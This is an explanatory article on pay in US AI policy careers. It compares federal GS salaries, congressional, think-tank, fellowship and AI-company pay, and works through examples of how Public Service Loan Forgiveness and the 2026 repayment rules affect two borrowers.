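# Government pay and student loan forgiveness in US AI policy careers

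## How government pay is set and what it buys in Washington

AI policy is the work of deciding how governments should use, test and regulate artificial intelligence. In the United States, much of this work happens in Washington, D.C., at federal agencies, Congress, think tanks and other nonprofits, and AI companies. These employers compete for many of the same people but pay on very different scales.

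A new public policy master's graduate with federal student loans might have four job offers. An agency offers an analyst's post at $70,623 a year, and a member of the House of Representatives offers a junior job in a chamber where full-time pay starts at $45,000. A think tank offers a research post, and an AI company offers a policy job for much more than the other three. The loans complicate the comparison, because Public Service Loan Forgiveness (PSLF), a federal programme, cancels the remaining balance on a borrower's Direct Loans after 120 qualifying payments made while working full time for a government or a qualifying nonprofit.

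### Grades, steps and promotions

A federal agency bases its salary offer on a public pay table, the General Schedule (GS), which covers about 1.5 million white-collar federal civil servants. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, administers it. The table has 15 grades of ten steps each, according to OPM's *General Schedule*. Agencies assign each job a grade based on its difficulty and responsibility, and applicants must qualify for that grade.

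A degree is enough to qualify for the lower grades. FERC, the federal energy regulator, reproduces OPM's standard for administrative and management posts, which include many policy jobs. A bachelor's degree qualifies a person for GS-5, a year of graduate study or a very good undergraduate record for GS-7, a master's or a related law degree for GS-9, and a doctorate for GS-11. From GS-12 upwards, applicants need a year of specialised experience equivalent to the next grade down, whatever their degree, but that year can come from outside government. My Federal Retirement's *2027 GS Pay Scale (Freeze)* (2026) gives the example of a private-sector cybersecurity specialist who could qualify for GS-12 without an advanced degree.

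New staff usually start at step 1. An agency may offer a higher step to a newcomer with superior qualifications, but someone already in federal service can get one only based on an earlier federal salary. People therefore have the most room to negotiate before their first federal appointment.

After that, pay rises through steps within a grade and promotions to higher grades. Each step adds about 3% of salary. Employees who perform acceptably move up after one year at each of steps 1 to 3, two years at each of steps 4 to 6, and three years at each of steps 7 to 9, so going from step 1 to step 10 takes 18 years. An outstanding rating can bring one extra step a year. Promotion to a higher grade raises pay much more. It generally requires at least a year in the lower grade, and the raise must equal at least two steps of the old grade. For example, someone at GS-12 step 5 in Washington earns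 $116,071 in 2026. Two more steps would bring that to $122,899, which is above GS-13 step 1, so a promotion would put them at GS-13 step 2, which pays $125,845.

These Washington figures include locality pay, a percentage the government adds to base pay depending on where the job is. The Washington rate is 33.94% in 2026, which raises a GS-9 base salary of $52,727 to the $70,623 the agency offered. The Washington salaries below come from OPM's *Salary Table 2026-DCB*, and the base rates from My Federal Retirement.

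| Grade | Usual way in | Base pay, step 1 | Washington, step 1 | Washington, step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-9 | Master's or related law degree | $52,727 | $70,623 | $91,815 |
| GS-11 | Doctorate, or a year at GS-9 level | $63,795 | $85,447 | $111,087 |
| GS-12 | A year at GS-11 level | $76,463 | $102,415 | $133,142 |
| GS-13 | A year at GS-12 level | $90,925 | $121,785 | $158,322 |
| GS-14 | A year at GS-13 level | $107,446 | $143,913 | $187,093 |
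| GS-15 | A year at GS-14 level | $126,384 | $169,279 | $197,200 |

Many entry-level posts have a career ladder, a series of grades an employee can climb without competing for a new job. OPM's example, for human resources, runs from GS-7 through GS-9 and GS-11 to GS-12 in four years. A master's graduate joins such a ladder at GS-9 and, at 2026 rates, earns $70,623 in the first year, $85,447 in the second and $102,415 in the third. A GS-13 post in the fourth year would pay $121,785, 72% more than the first-year salary. Staying at GS-9 for the same three years would raise the salary by 10%, to $77,687.

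The last promotion on that path, to GS-13, is uncertain because employees usually have to win a competition for it, and OPM warns that no promotion is guaranteed. Half of federal human resources staff are at GS-11 or GS-12, and 37% are at GS-13 or above. A graduate whose career ladder ends at GS-12 would earn $105,829 in the fourth year without winning a competitive promotion. Two jobs that start at GS-9 can therefore lead to very different pay, depending on the top grade in the announcement.

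At the top of the table, the law caps combined base and locality pay at the rate for Level IV of the Executive Schedule (the separate pay scale for senior political appointees), which is $197,200 in 2026. In Washington, GS-15 reaches this cap at step 6, so steps 6 to 10 all pay the same. Without the cap, step 10 would pay about $220,065. An employee who starts at GS-15 step 1 reaches the cap after seven years and can then spend eleven more moving through steps that don't increase their pay. Managers in the Senior Executive Service and staff in senior scientific posts receive no locality pay, but they can earn up to $228,000 if their agency has a certified appraisal system, according to OPM's *January 2026 Pay Schedules* (2026).

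### What locality pay measures

The 33.94% locality payment is based on a comparison of federal salaries with what other employers in the area, including state and local governments, pay for the same level of work. The Congressional Research Service (2021) states that locality payments are not based on cost-of-living indicators, and FEDweek's *Locality Pay is Not Based on Cost of Living* quotes OPM as saying the system is "not designed to equalize living standards" across the country.

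OPM's *Fact Sheets* describe how the pay disparity is calculated. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has a large survey of wages by occupation and area, which does not record the level of the work, and a much smaller survey that does. A regression combines the two to estimate what each occupation earns at each grade in each area. The Bureau and OPM then average these estimates, weighting each job by the number of federal employees who do it, to get one non-federal figure for the area. The pay disparity is the percentage difference between that figure and the corresponding federal figure.

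The law requires a single locality pay percentage for each area, so a machine-learning researcher and an accounts clerk in Washington both get 33.94%. High pay at AI companies has little effect on that rate because the calculation weights jobs by federal employment, and few federal employees do comparable work. The San Francisco area has the highest rate, 46.34%, and places outside any named area get 17.06%.

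The measured pay gap does not determine the raise. The President's Pay Agent, a panel of the Secretary of Labor and two agency directors, has acknowledged in a report published by OPM that Congress or the president has overridden the statutory formula for closing pay gaps every year after its first. In the same report, the Pay Agent also acknowledges that the method does not help find the market rate for a particular occupation.

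In January 2026 the override raised base pay by 1% and held locality percentages at their 2025 levels, which was worth about $700 a year to a GS-9 in Washington. Wagner (2026), in *Trump formally proposes pay freeze for most federal workers*, reported in late August that the president had proposed a 2027 pay freeze for most civilians and a 3.8% raise for law enforcement, and had told the Speaker of the House that the plan would not hurt recruitment. In November, unions tried to get Congress to write a raise of at least 3.8% for everyone into the next spending agreement (Wagner, *Unions call for 3.8% pay raise as part of funding deal*, 2026; Federal News Network, *Unions urge Congress to reject Trump’s federal pay freeze*, 2026).

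Congress seems unlikely to pass a civilian raise. The current funding law expires on 11 December 2026, and as of 11 November My Federal Retirement had found no bill text containing a civilian raise. A House committee had already rejected a 3.1% raise, and Congress has overridden a presidential pay freeze only twice in recent history, in 2008 and 2019. The final pay order should come in mid-to-late December.

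A pay freeze stops the January adjustment but not step increases or promotions. The graduate who moves from GS-9 to GS-11 in 2027 would still gain almost $15,000, but someone at the top of a grade would gain nothing while prices kept rising.

### A monthly budget

Whether the step 1 salary of $70,623 is enough to live on in Washington depends first on take-home pay. The estimate below is for a single person without children who earns that salary and lives in the District of Columbia. It subtracts federal income tax, using the 2026 brackets and standard deduction, District income tax with the same deduction, and Social Security and Medicare tax at 7.65%. It also subtracts the 4.4% of pay that recent federal hires contribute to their pension and a 5% contribution to the Thrift Savings Plan, the government's version of a 401(k) retirement account. The estimate uses 5% because agencies match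 contributions up to that level.

| Per month, 2026 | GS-9 | GS-13 |
|---|---|---|
| Gross salary | $5,885 | $10,149 |
| Social Security and Medicare tax | −$450 | −$776 |
| Federal income tax | −$494 | −$1,385 |
| District income tax | −$243 | −$572 |
| Pension contribution | −$259 | −$447 |
| Thrift Savings Plan | −$294 | −$507 |
| Take-home pay | $4,145 | $6,462 |
| Basic living costs | −$3,360 | −$3,360 |
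| Left over | $785 | $3,102 |

The line for living costs starts from the living wage that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculate, which covers what a person needs for housing, food, transport and medical care, but not restaurants, holidays or savings. Issue One, a nonprofit that campaigns on political reform, put that wage for a single adult in Washington at about $48,700 in 2023 and about $49,700 when it published its analysis of congressional pay. Taxed in the same way, $49,700 leaves about $3,360 a month.

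The basic-costs figure is the least certain number in the table because it predates 2026 prices. If basic costs have risen by 10% since then, the GS-9 has about $450 left each month and the GS-13 still has more than $2,700. How much is left depends mostly on rent. Under the common rule that rent should take no more than 30% of gross pay, a GS-9 can afford about $1,770 a month and a GS-13 about $3,040, which readers can compare with current listings.

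A GS-9 salary is enough for one careful person to live on in Washington after a retirement contribution, but a student loan payment of a few hundred dollars would take a large part of what remains. The salary is not enough to support a child as well. By GS-13, the same loan payment is a minor expense. Money is tight for a year or two for a graduate on a career ladder, and for much longer if promotions stall.

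### Congress

Congressional staff are not on the General Schedule. Each member's office sets its own salaries, up to a maximum set by the chamber. The House has also had a minimum of $45,000 since September 2022. Issue One found that staff assistants, who hold the entry-level job in a Washington office, typically earned about $53,600 in 2023. The figure was about $55,200 in the House and $50,700 in the Senate, which had no minimum. One in five House staff assistants and two in five in the Senate earned less than the living wage.

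This was an improvement on 2020, when some 70% of staff assistants fell below that line. In 2021, the year before the floor took effect, 11% of all Washington-based staff in each chamber earned less than a living wage. By 2023 the share was 2.8% in the House and 7.6% in the Senate, which suggests that the floor caused much of the drop in the House. The floor is still low for Washington. In Roll Call's *Can knowledge be power?*, from February 2026, Anne Meeker of the POPVOX Foundation, a former congressional staffer, called $45,000 a "tough sell" in the city, above all for people who support children or parents.

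The legislative assistants and committee staff who work on AI bills generally earn more than staff assistants, who mostly answer phones and run the front office, but the gap varies by office. The House publishes every staffer's pay each quarter, so a candidate can look up what an office paid the last person in the job before proposing a salary.

### Higher pay for technical staff

The government can pay more than the ordinary GS table in several ways, nearly all of which favour engineers and scientists over policy analysts. OPM can approve special rates above the normal GS rates for occupations that agencies struggle to fill; OPM's *Federal Employee Compensation Package* mentions entry-level IT specialists as an example. Agencies may also pay recruitment, relocation and retention incentives, and may repay up to $10,000 a year of an employee's federal student loans, to a lifetime limit of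 $60,000. All of this is at the agency's discretion, so a candidate has to ask.

The government's main point of contact with AI developers for testing their systems is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), previously the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, which uses pay bands. A band merges one or more grades into a wide range, which gives managers more freedom in setting a new hire's salary. In NIST's 2026 table for Washington, scientists and engineers at the GS-13 and GS-14 levels earn from $121,785 to $187,093, and the administrative band for GS-9 to GS-11 runs from $70,623 to $111,087. The floor and the $197,200 ceiling are the same as in the General Schedule.

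The centre has used this flexibility. NIST advertised for a research scientist to study AI systems in real-world settings under direct-hire authority, a faster hiring procedure for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates. FreshGovJobs' *AI Research Scientist, Applied Systems* (2026), a job site's copy of a listing from that February, gives the salary as $121,785 to $197,200.

The largest recent effort is the US Tech Force, which OPM launched in December 2025 to bring early-career technologists into agencies for about two years. Fortune (2025) reported expected salaries of $150,000 to $200,000, with most posts at GS-13 and GS-14. Those salaries are high for the ordinary pay table. In Washington, GS-13 pay passes $150,000 only at step 8, and $200,000 is above the cap. The programme mainly offers young engineers a higher grade than a degree alone would bring. A GS-14 software posting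 from early 2026 on USAJOBS, the federal jobs site, asked for no degree but required a year of experience at GS-13 level and a passing score on a coding test, so few policy graduates would qualify.

Tech Force hiring has run behind plan. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said in November 2026 that about 500 engineers had started work, against a goal of 1,000 for the first cohort (FedScoop, *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*, 2026). In June the number had been about 60. A Defense Department branch of the programme opened that month, according to Graham's *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent* (2026). One defence posting still open in December, OPM's *Mission Engineer*, pays $143,913 to $187,093 in Washington for a two-year term that can be extended to four. Tech Force appointees have no right to another federal job when their appointments end.

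People who come from a technology company face a further financial cost. *US Tech Force*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, says that conflict-of-interest rules bar federal employees from taking outside compensation, so recruits from the programme's partner companies must resign or go on unpaid leave. Much of a technology worker's pay is company stock that vests over several years. The programme expects recruits to keep this stock, but employers and agency ethics offices may have to decide case by case, and the decision can change when a recruit moves to a new project. This uncertainty matters most to the experienced engineering managers the programme wants from industry, because they have the most unvested stock.

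## What pay comparisons and job postings show

Two official comparisons of federal and non-federal pay have conflicting headline results. The Federal Salary Council's *Level of Comparability Payments for January 2026* (2025), written to advise the President's Pay Agent, puts non-federal salaries 24.72% above federal salaries for the same level of work. The Congressional Budget Office's *Comparing the Compensation of Federal and Private-Sector Employees in 2022* (2024), which counts benefits as well as salaries, concludes that the government spent about 5% more on its staff than it would have at private-sector rates. Both find that the government pays less for people with graduate degrees, who hold most AI policy jobs.

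### Comparing jobs

The Council's figure comes from the method used to set locality pay, which matches jobs by grade. In March 2024, non-federal salaries were 56.57% above General Schedule base pay. Locality payments, which averaged 25.54%, reduced that gap to 24.72%. The gap has stayed above 20% since March 2007, according to Federal News Network's *Federal pay rates are falling nearly 25% short of the private sector*.

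The federal pay gap has probably widened since 2024. The legal formula, which aims to leave a gap of 5%, would have raised locality pay by an average of 18.88% in 2026. In its coverage of the president's pay plan, MeriTalk reported a figure of 20.6% for 2027. That implies a gap of about 27%.

The method is weakest for a single grade in a single city. In Dothan, Alabama, one odd estimate for GS-13 moved the measured gap by almost 48 percentage points in a year. The Washington figures also look strange, because the Council's tables put the average non-federal salary at $193,546 for GS-13 work and $193,549 for GS-14 work, although GS-14 jobs carry more responsibility. The gap that remains after adding Washington's current locality payment to federal pay is 41% at GS-13 and only 18% at GS-14.

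The officials responsible for the method also disagree about it. In 2024 the President's Pay Agent, then made up of Biden appointees, saw a substantial and growing pay gap. The Pay Agent's *Report on Locality-Based Comparability Payments for the General Schedule* (2025), signed by Trump appointees, dismisses the results as implausible and recommends that the government compare benefits as well as pay.

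### Comparing people

CBO compares workers instead of jobs. It takes wages for 1,155 federal and 25,564 private-sector workers from the Current Population Survey, a monthly household survey. It adjusts for education, occupation, experience, location, employer size and demographic traits, and adds an estimate of what each employer spends on benefits. The table gives federal pay relative to that of similar private-sector workers.

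| Highest degree | Wages | Benefits | Total compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | −10% | +44% | +5% |
| Master's | −17% | +28% | −4% |
| Professional degree or doctorate | −29% | +1% | −22% |
| All workers, including those without degrees | −10% | +43% | +5% |

A policy analyst with a master's degree gives up a sixth of the private-sector wage, and federal benefits make up most of the difference. A lawyer or a PhD gives up more than a quarter, since workers with that much education averaged $62.30 an hour in government and $87.40 in the private sector. The government also spends no more on their benefits than private employers do.

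Benefits explain why the two headline figures have opposite signs, but CBO and the Council also disagree about salaries. As a share of federal pay, the measure the Council uses, CBO's wage gap is about 11%, less than half the Council's figure. One possible reason is that federal employees reach senior positions sooner. A GS-13 may then have fewer years of experience than someone doing the same level of work at a company, so comparing jobs would make the federal employee look more underpaid than comparing people with similar experience would. CBO's figure also depends on its use of large private employers as the benchmark. Without the adjustment for employer size, its 10% wage gap would shrink to 4%.

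For someone considering an AI company, the CBO study's main weakness is that it reports averages and leaves out stock options. Federal wages vary much less than private ones. Among workers with a bachelor's degree, the median federal employee earned more than the median private employee, but very high private salaries pulled the private average above the federal one. AI companies pay such salaries, so the averages understate what someone with an AI company offer gives up by choosing government, and may overstate the loss for someone whose alternative is an ordinary private job.

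The data are also from 2022. Federal wages were 3% above those of similar private-sector workers between 2011 and 2015 but 10% below by 2022, mainly because Congress and presidents kept federal raises smaller than private ones. A pay freeze in 2027 would tend to widen that gap.

### Policy salaries at AI companies

Job postings are more direct evidence of AI policy pay. At Anthropic, one of the largest AI developers, recent base salaries for federal policy work start at about $230,000. *Policy Planning & Operations, US Federal*, which closed in April 2026, listed that salary for running the logistics of the company's government relations. *External Affairs*, an advocacy job, offers $265,000 to $295,000, and *Manager, National Security Policy* (2026) offered $295,000 to $345,000. In late 2025, Anthropic offered up to $460,000 for the head of its federal government relations.

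Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, offers lower salaries for much of its governance work. Its posting *Governance Manager, Frontier AI Safety and Policy, DeepMind* lists a salary of $188,000 to $205,000 plus a 15% target bonus. The job involves turning outside standards and oversight rules into internal practice, and it requires seven years' experience, three of them on the safety and governance of the most advanced AI. The salary is close to the Council's figure of $193,546 for non-federal work at GS-13 level in Washington, so it may be fairly ordinary for a job of that seniority.

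Google DeepMind's other governance salaries vary widely. *Researcher, Frontier Strategy and Governance, DeepMind* (2026) lists $156,000 to $228,000 plus equity, and *Senior Standards and Governance Manager, DeepMind* (2026) lists $228,000 to $248,000 plus equity. The company offered $221,000 to $311,000 plus a bonus and equity for its US frontier policy lead role.

Technical staff earn more than governance researchers for work on similar questions. A Google DeepMind research scientist who models risks for the company's safety framework can expect $207,000 to $300,000, a 20% target bonus and equity, according to Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, a jobs site. Both ends of that range are about a third higher than the governance researcher's. Pay for Google DeepMind's *Research Engineering Manager* goes up to $349,000. A policy graduate who expects to earn these technical salaries at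 a laboratory will overestimate how much pay they would give up by working in government.

Policy jobs at AI labs are also scarce. A posting usually means one vacancy, and a recent graduate would not qualify for the governance manager's job. Pay at other companies, including OpenAI, may differ.

### Nonprofits and fellowships

Nonprofit salaries overlap with federal ones. The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, has offered $75,000 to $115,000 to AI research fellows, who typically have two to six years' experience (Foundation for American Innovation). It has offered $100,000 to $130,000 to a research fellow in cybersecurity and AI (Foundation for American Innovation). Its *Job Listing* (2026) for a senior fellow in the same field gives $150,000 to $250,000, the top of which is well above the federal pay cap.

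Some nonprofit pay figures include benefits, so they overstate salary. The Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026) lists $90,000 to $110,000 or more, which includes health care and retirement contributions as well as salary.

The same institute runs the Horizon Fellowship, which places people in agencies, congressional offices and think tanks and pays them itself. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) sets out the terms for 2027:

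| Level | Typical experience | Base salary | Initial term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | Under 3 years, no PhD | $78,000 | 6 months |
| Fellow | 3 years or more, or a PhD | $130,000 | 12 months |
| Senior fellow | 12 years or more | $190,000 or more | 12 months |

Every fellow also gets $17,000 in place of benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving to Washington. The rate for fellows was $113,000 in 2026 and has since risen by 15%, in a year when most federal staff face a pay freeze. Fellows now earn more than a GS-13 at step 1. Junior fellows earn more than a GS-9 but can work only at think tanks.

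Horizon pays even more for experience the government needs quickly. Its AI Rapid Response Fellowship places AI security specialists in executive branch offices. Ogar (2026), in *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*, lists salaries of $170,000 to $200,000 or more for people with roughly two to six years' experience, and at least $250,000 for senior fellows. At these salaries, a fellow could earn more than the federal manager who directs their work.

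Shorter research fellowships pay less. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, pays fellows in its *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* a stipend of $21,000 for three months, or $7,000 a month.

### Equity, pensions and job security

Google DeepMind states that the pay in its US postings is base salary and excludes bonus, equity and benefits. Equity is the hardest of these to value. A $200,000 stock grant that vests evenly over four years adds $50,000 a year at the original share price, but $25,000 if the price halves. An employee who leaves after one year loses the remaining three-quarters of the grant. Google's shares trade publicly, so an employee can sell them once they vest. Equity in a private company may grow faster, but the holder may be unable to sell it for years.

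The main benefit that government offers and most companies do not is a pension, and its value depends on how long a person stays. The basic federal pension requires five years of service and pays 1% of the employee's average salary in their three highest-paid years for each year worked. At current pay rates, someone who joins at GS-13 at age 33 and leaves at 38 would get about $6,600 a year from age 62. That amount does not rise with prices before then, so with 2.5% inflation it would buy what about $3,700 buys today. The employee would have paid in about $28,000 and might have done nearly as well by putting that money in safe bonds.

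The pension is worth much more to people who spend a career in government. In 2022, benefits for workers with a master's degree cost the federal government $7.30 an hour more than they cost private employers, equal to 14% of the federal wage. Most of the extra cost of federal benefits is for retirement. But CBO cites research in which workers were willing to pay only a small part of what a larger pension cost to provide.

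Job security used to be a clearer advantage. CBO judged in 2024 that federal jobs were more secure than many private ones, but in 2025 the Trump administration dismissed thousands of probationary employees, most of them recent hires, and cut many more jobs through layoffs and paid resignations. New recruits have the weakest protection against dismissal, so a federal job offers them less security than the older research suggests. Fellowships offer little security either, since Horizon guarantees only the first term. Still, more than 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time policy or government jobs, according to the announcement Binghamton University published.

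### A mid-career comparison

Consider a single person aged 33 in Washington with a master's degree and seven years' policy experience, three of them on advanced AI. This person could plausibly get any of four jobs:

- a GS-13 post at step 1, at the 2026 rate
- a Horizon fellowship on the 2027 terms
- a think tank post at $130,000, the top of the Foundation for American Innovation's range for a research fellow in cybersecurity and AI
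- the Google DeepMind governance manager's job, at the middle of its salary range

The estimates below assume that employers other than Horizon spend $8,000 on health insurance. Retirement matches are 5% of salary at the agency and the company, and 6% at the think tank. The pension is worth nothing to someone who leaves early and up to 14% of salary to someone who stays. The company pays its full target bonus, and equity is worth between nothing and $50,000 a year, because the governance manager's posting does not mention a grant. The think tank also pays a bonus but does not state the size, so the total excludes it.

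| Per year, before tax | GS-13 | Horizon fellow | Think tank | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | $121,800 | $130,000 | $130,000 | $196,500 |
| Bonus | – | – | Not stated | $29,500 |
| Health insurance and retirement match | $14,100 | $17,000 | $15,800 | $17,800 |
| Pension | $0–$17,300 | – | – | – |
| Equity | – | – | – | $0–$50,000 |
| Total compensation | $135,900–$153,200 | $147,000 | $145,800 | $243,800–$293,800 |

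Financially, the agency, the fellowship and the think tank are within about $17,000 of one another, and their ranking depends on how long the person would stay in government, so money is not much of a reason to choose one over another.

The company pays about $74,700 more in salary than the agency, or roughly $45,000 more after tax. The pre-tax gap in total compensation is between $91,000 and $158,000. Benefits close most of the gap for the average federal worker with a master's degree, but not in this case, because the company offers similar insurance and retirement savings and its bonus alone is worth more than the federal pension.

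The salary gap depends heavily on the starting grade. Someone with this much experience might qualify for GS-14, which would cut the gap to about $52,600. Step 1 is also low for a GS-13. The average GS-13 in Washington earns about $141,000, based on the Council's 2024 average adjusted for the 1.7% raise in OPM's *January 2025 Pay Schedules* (2025) and the 1% raise in 2026.

The choice of company matters even more. The midpoint of the range for Anthropic's external affairs job is $280,000 in base salary alone, or 2.3 times the GS-13 salary. The AI Rapid Response Fellowship would pay this person close to the Google DeepMind salary for work in a federal office, but only for a limited term.

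## What Public Service Loan Forgiveness is worth

The value of PSLF depends on how much a person owes and how fast their salary rises. A lawyer who owes $150,000 and spends ten years at a federal agency can save about $92,000. A policy graduate who owes $65,000 and is promoted through the GS grades will probably save nothing, because under the July 2026 repayment rules they would pay off the loan before they qualify for forgiveness.

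### The conditions

Most of the conditions are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Public Service Loan Forgiveness Program (PSLF)* (2024):

- The debt must consist of federal Direct Loans, and the borrower must not be in default. Private loans never qualify. Older federal loans that banks issued qualify only after the borrower consolidates them into a Direct Loan.
- The borrower must use a qualifying repayment plan. Ten-year standard repayment qualifies but leaves nothing to forgive, so in practice this means an income-driven plan.
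- Full-time work means an average of at least 30 hours a week, in one qualifying job or several.
- The employer must be a government body, a 501(c)(3) or one of a few other kinds of nonprofit.
- The borrower must make 120 monthly payments while working for such employers. The payments need not be consecutive, so someone can leave for a company and return later with their credit intact. They must have a qualifying job both when they make the last payment and when they apply.

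The borrower owes no federal income tax on the amount forgiven. Income-driven plans also forgive debt, whoever the employer is, but only after a much longer period. Edfinancial, a federal loan servicer, warns that this forgiveness may count as taxable income.

### Which AI policy employers count

Every federal agency qualifies, as do state and local governments, and congressional staff are also eligible. The statute counts full-time government jobs, excluding only "time served as a member of Congress", as quoted in the Negotiators for Consumer Advocates and Legal Aid Organizations' *Proposal to amend proposed 34 CFR § 685.219(b)(27) [Definition of Qualifying Employer]* (2025).

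A think tank with 501(c)(3) status qualifies whatever its staff work on. An advocacy group with 501(c)(4) status, which allows more lobbying, usually does not. To qualify, it would have to devote most of its staff to services on a fixed list, which includes public health, law enforcement and early childhood education but not AI policy. Some organisations run a 501(c)(3) and a 501(c)(4) side by side, so a candidate should ask which one would employ them.

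AI companies don't qualify, even those organised as public benefit corporations, because they are for-profit businesses. For-profit government contractors don't qualify either. Texas A&M University-San Antonio explains that eligibility depends on the direct employer's status, so a consultant who works full time inside an agency earns no credit if a for-profit firm employs them.

Fellowships such as Horizon's are harder to classify because Horizon pays the fellows but the host organisation directs their work. The regulation normally treats a person as an employee of the organisation that issues their W-2, the annual wage statement. Granted AI's *Horizon Institute For Public Service* lists Horizon as a 501(c)(3), so fellowship months should count if Horizon issues the W-2, even when the host would not qualify on its own.

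It is unclear whether Horizon's fellows are W-2 employees. Binghamton University's announcement promises a "full-time salary", which suggests they are, but the $17,000 "benefits-equivalent stipend" could also mean that they are not. The ReNew Democracy Foundation makes its congressional fellows W-2 employees, while TechCongress's Congressional Innovation Fellowship offers a stipend of $6,500 a month and a health insurance supplement. Fellows with large loans should get written confirmation of whether they will receive a W-2 before accepting, because a year that doesn't count toward forgiveness delays it by a year.

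### The loan changes of July 2026

A 2025 budget law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, replaced most repayment plans for anyone who takes out a federal student loan on or after 1 July 2026. These borrowers have two choices, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Major July Changes to Federal Student Loan Repayment* (2026). The Tiered Standard Plan has fixed payments over 10 to 25 years, depending on the debt, and earns no PSLF credit. The Repayment Assistance Plan (RAP) bases payments on income and does earn credit. New borrowers who don't choose a plan are put in Tiered Standard, so a new civil servant could make years of payments that don't count toward forgiveness.

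RAP payments depend on adjusted gross income (AGI), which is roughly salary minus pre-tax retirement contributions. The rate is 1% for incomes just above $10,000 and rises by one percentage point for every further $10,000, up to 10% above $100,000:

Monthly payment = (AGI × rate ÷ 12) − $50 for each dependant, with a minimum of $10

*The Future of Federal Loan Repayment*, a presentation by Education Department staff (Hardy, Battelini and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a single borrower with an AGI of $95,000, who pays 9% of it, or $712.50 a month. The rate applies to the whole income, so a small change in AGI can noticeably change the payment. A GS-9 in Washington who puts 5% of salary into a traditional Thrift Savings Plan account has an AGI of about $67,100 and pays $335 a month. Without that contribution, the payment would be $412.

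Marriage can raise the payment much more. RAP counts both incomes when a couple files taxes jointly, so a spouse who earns $200,000 at an AI company could add over $1,600 a month. Filing separately avoids this but can raise the couple's tax bill.

RAP also stops debts from growing. If a full, on-time payment doesn't cover the month's interest, the government waives the unpaid interest. If the payment reduces the principal by less than $50, the government raises the reduction to $50 or the size of the payment, whichever is smaller.

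People who borrowed only before July 2026 can still use Income-Based Repayment (IBR). Under IBR, those who first borrowed after mid-2014 pay 10% of income above a protected amount (about $23,900 for a single person in 2026), capped at the ten-year standard payment. According to the U.S. Department of Education's *Fact Sheet*, a single borrower with an income of $45,000 pays $150 a month under RAP and $176 under earlier plans. But above $100,000, a single borrower pays about $200 a month more under RAP than under the IBR formula, and RAP has no cap.

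The other older plans are closing. A court order ended the SAVE plan in March 2026. According to NASFAA, the association of student aid administrators, Pay As You Earn closes to new enrolments on 1 July 2027 and ends a year later. Income-Contingent Repayment also ends by July 2028. Borrowers who take out even one new loan or consolidate old ones lose access to IBR for all their Direct Loans. Someone with undergraduate debt who borrows for a master's degree in 2027 will therefore have to repay the undergraduate loans under the new rules as well.

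For new borrowers, the same law ended Grad PLUS loans, which had let graduate students borrow up to the full cost of attendance. New students on most master's and doctoral programmes can now borrow $20,500 a year and $100,000 in total, while law students can borrow $50,000 a year and $200,000 in total. Many students who had already started keep the old limits for a time, and lawsuits over parts of the new limits are under way. Students who cover the shortfall with private loans get no forgiveness on those loans.

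### Two borrowers, year by year

The policy graduate in this example owes $41,000 from a two-year master's, the most the new limits allow, and $24,000 from college, for a total of $65,000. Federal Student Aid's *Interest Rates for Federal Direct Loans First Disbursed Between July 1, 2026* (2026) lists 2026–27 rates of 8.07% on graduate loans and 6.52% on undergraduate loans, so the policy graduate's average rate is 7.5%. The lawyer owes $150,000 at 8.07%.

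Both borrowers are single, work in Washington, use RAP and contribute 5% of salary to a traditional Thrift Savings Plan account. Pay rates stay at 2026 levels, so their salaries rise only through steps and promotions. The policy graduate starts at GS-9 and wins a competitive promotion to GS-13 in the fifth year. The lawyer starts as an attorney at GS-11 and reaches GS-14 in the fifth year. Each payment is based on that year's income, although real payments are usually based on the previous tax return and so rise a little later.

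| Year | Policy graduate's grade and salary | Monthly payment | Debt at year end | Lawyer's grade and salary | Monthly payment | Debt at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GS-9, $70,600 | $335 | $64,400 | GS-11, $85,400 | $541 | $149,400 |
| 2 | GS-11, $85,400 | $541 | $62,700 | GS-12, $102,400 | $730 | $148,800 |
| 3 | GS-12, $102,400 | $730 | $58,500 | GS-13, $121,800 | $964 | $148,200 |
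| 4 | GS-12, $105,800 | $838 | $52,600 | GS-13, $125,800 | $996 | $147,600 |
| 5 | GS-13, $121,800 | $964 | $44,700 | GS-14, $143,900 | $1,139 | $145,800 |
| 6 | GS-13, $125,800 | $996 | $35,800 | GS-14, $148,700 | $1,177 | $143,300 |
| 7 | GS-13, $129,900 | $1,028 | $25,800 | GS-14, $153,500 | $1,215 | $140,200 |
| 8 | GS-13, $134,000 | $1,061 | $14,700 | GS-14, $158,300 | $1,253 | $136,300 |
| 9 | GS-13, $134,000 | $1,061 | $2,600 | GS-14, $158,300 | $1,253 | $132,100 |
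| 10 | GS-13, $138,000 | $1,093 | $0 | GS-14, $163,100 | $1,291 | $127,100, then forgiven |

The policy graduate finishes repaying the loan three months into the tenth year, so there is nothing left to forgive. The next table compares both results with ten-year standard repayment, and with what the same people would pay under IBR if all their loans were older. New borrowers with debts this large can no longer choose a ten-year standard plan, but they can match it by paying extra each month.

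| | Policy graduate, RAP | Policy graduate, IBR | Lawyer, RAP | Lawyer, IBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total paid, ten-year standard | $92,600 | $92,600 | $219,100 | $219,100 |
| Total paid, seeking PSLF | $93,300 | $80,500 | $126,700 | $105,400 |
| Amount forgiven | $0 | $22,700 | $127,100 | $165,700 |
| Saving | −$700 | $12,100 | $92,300 | $113,700 |
| Saving per year | −$70 | $1,200 | $9,200 | $11,400 |

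Under RAP, the policy graduate pays slightly more than on the standard schedule because lower payments in the first three years leave more interest to pay later. On this career path, PSLF forgives something only if the starting debt is above about $70,000. A student who borrowed the usual undergraduate maximum of $31,000 and the new maximum for a two-year master's would owe $72,000 before interest. Few new policy graduates promoted this quickly will therefore have much forgiven.

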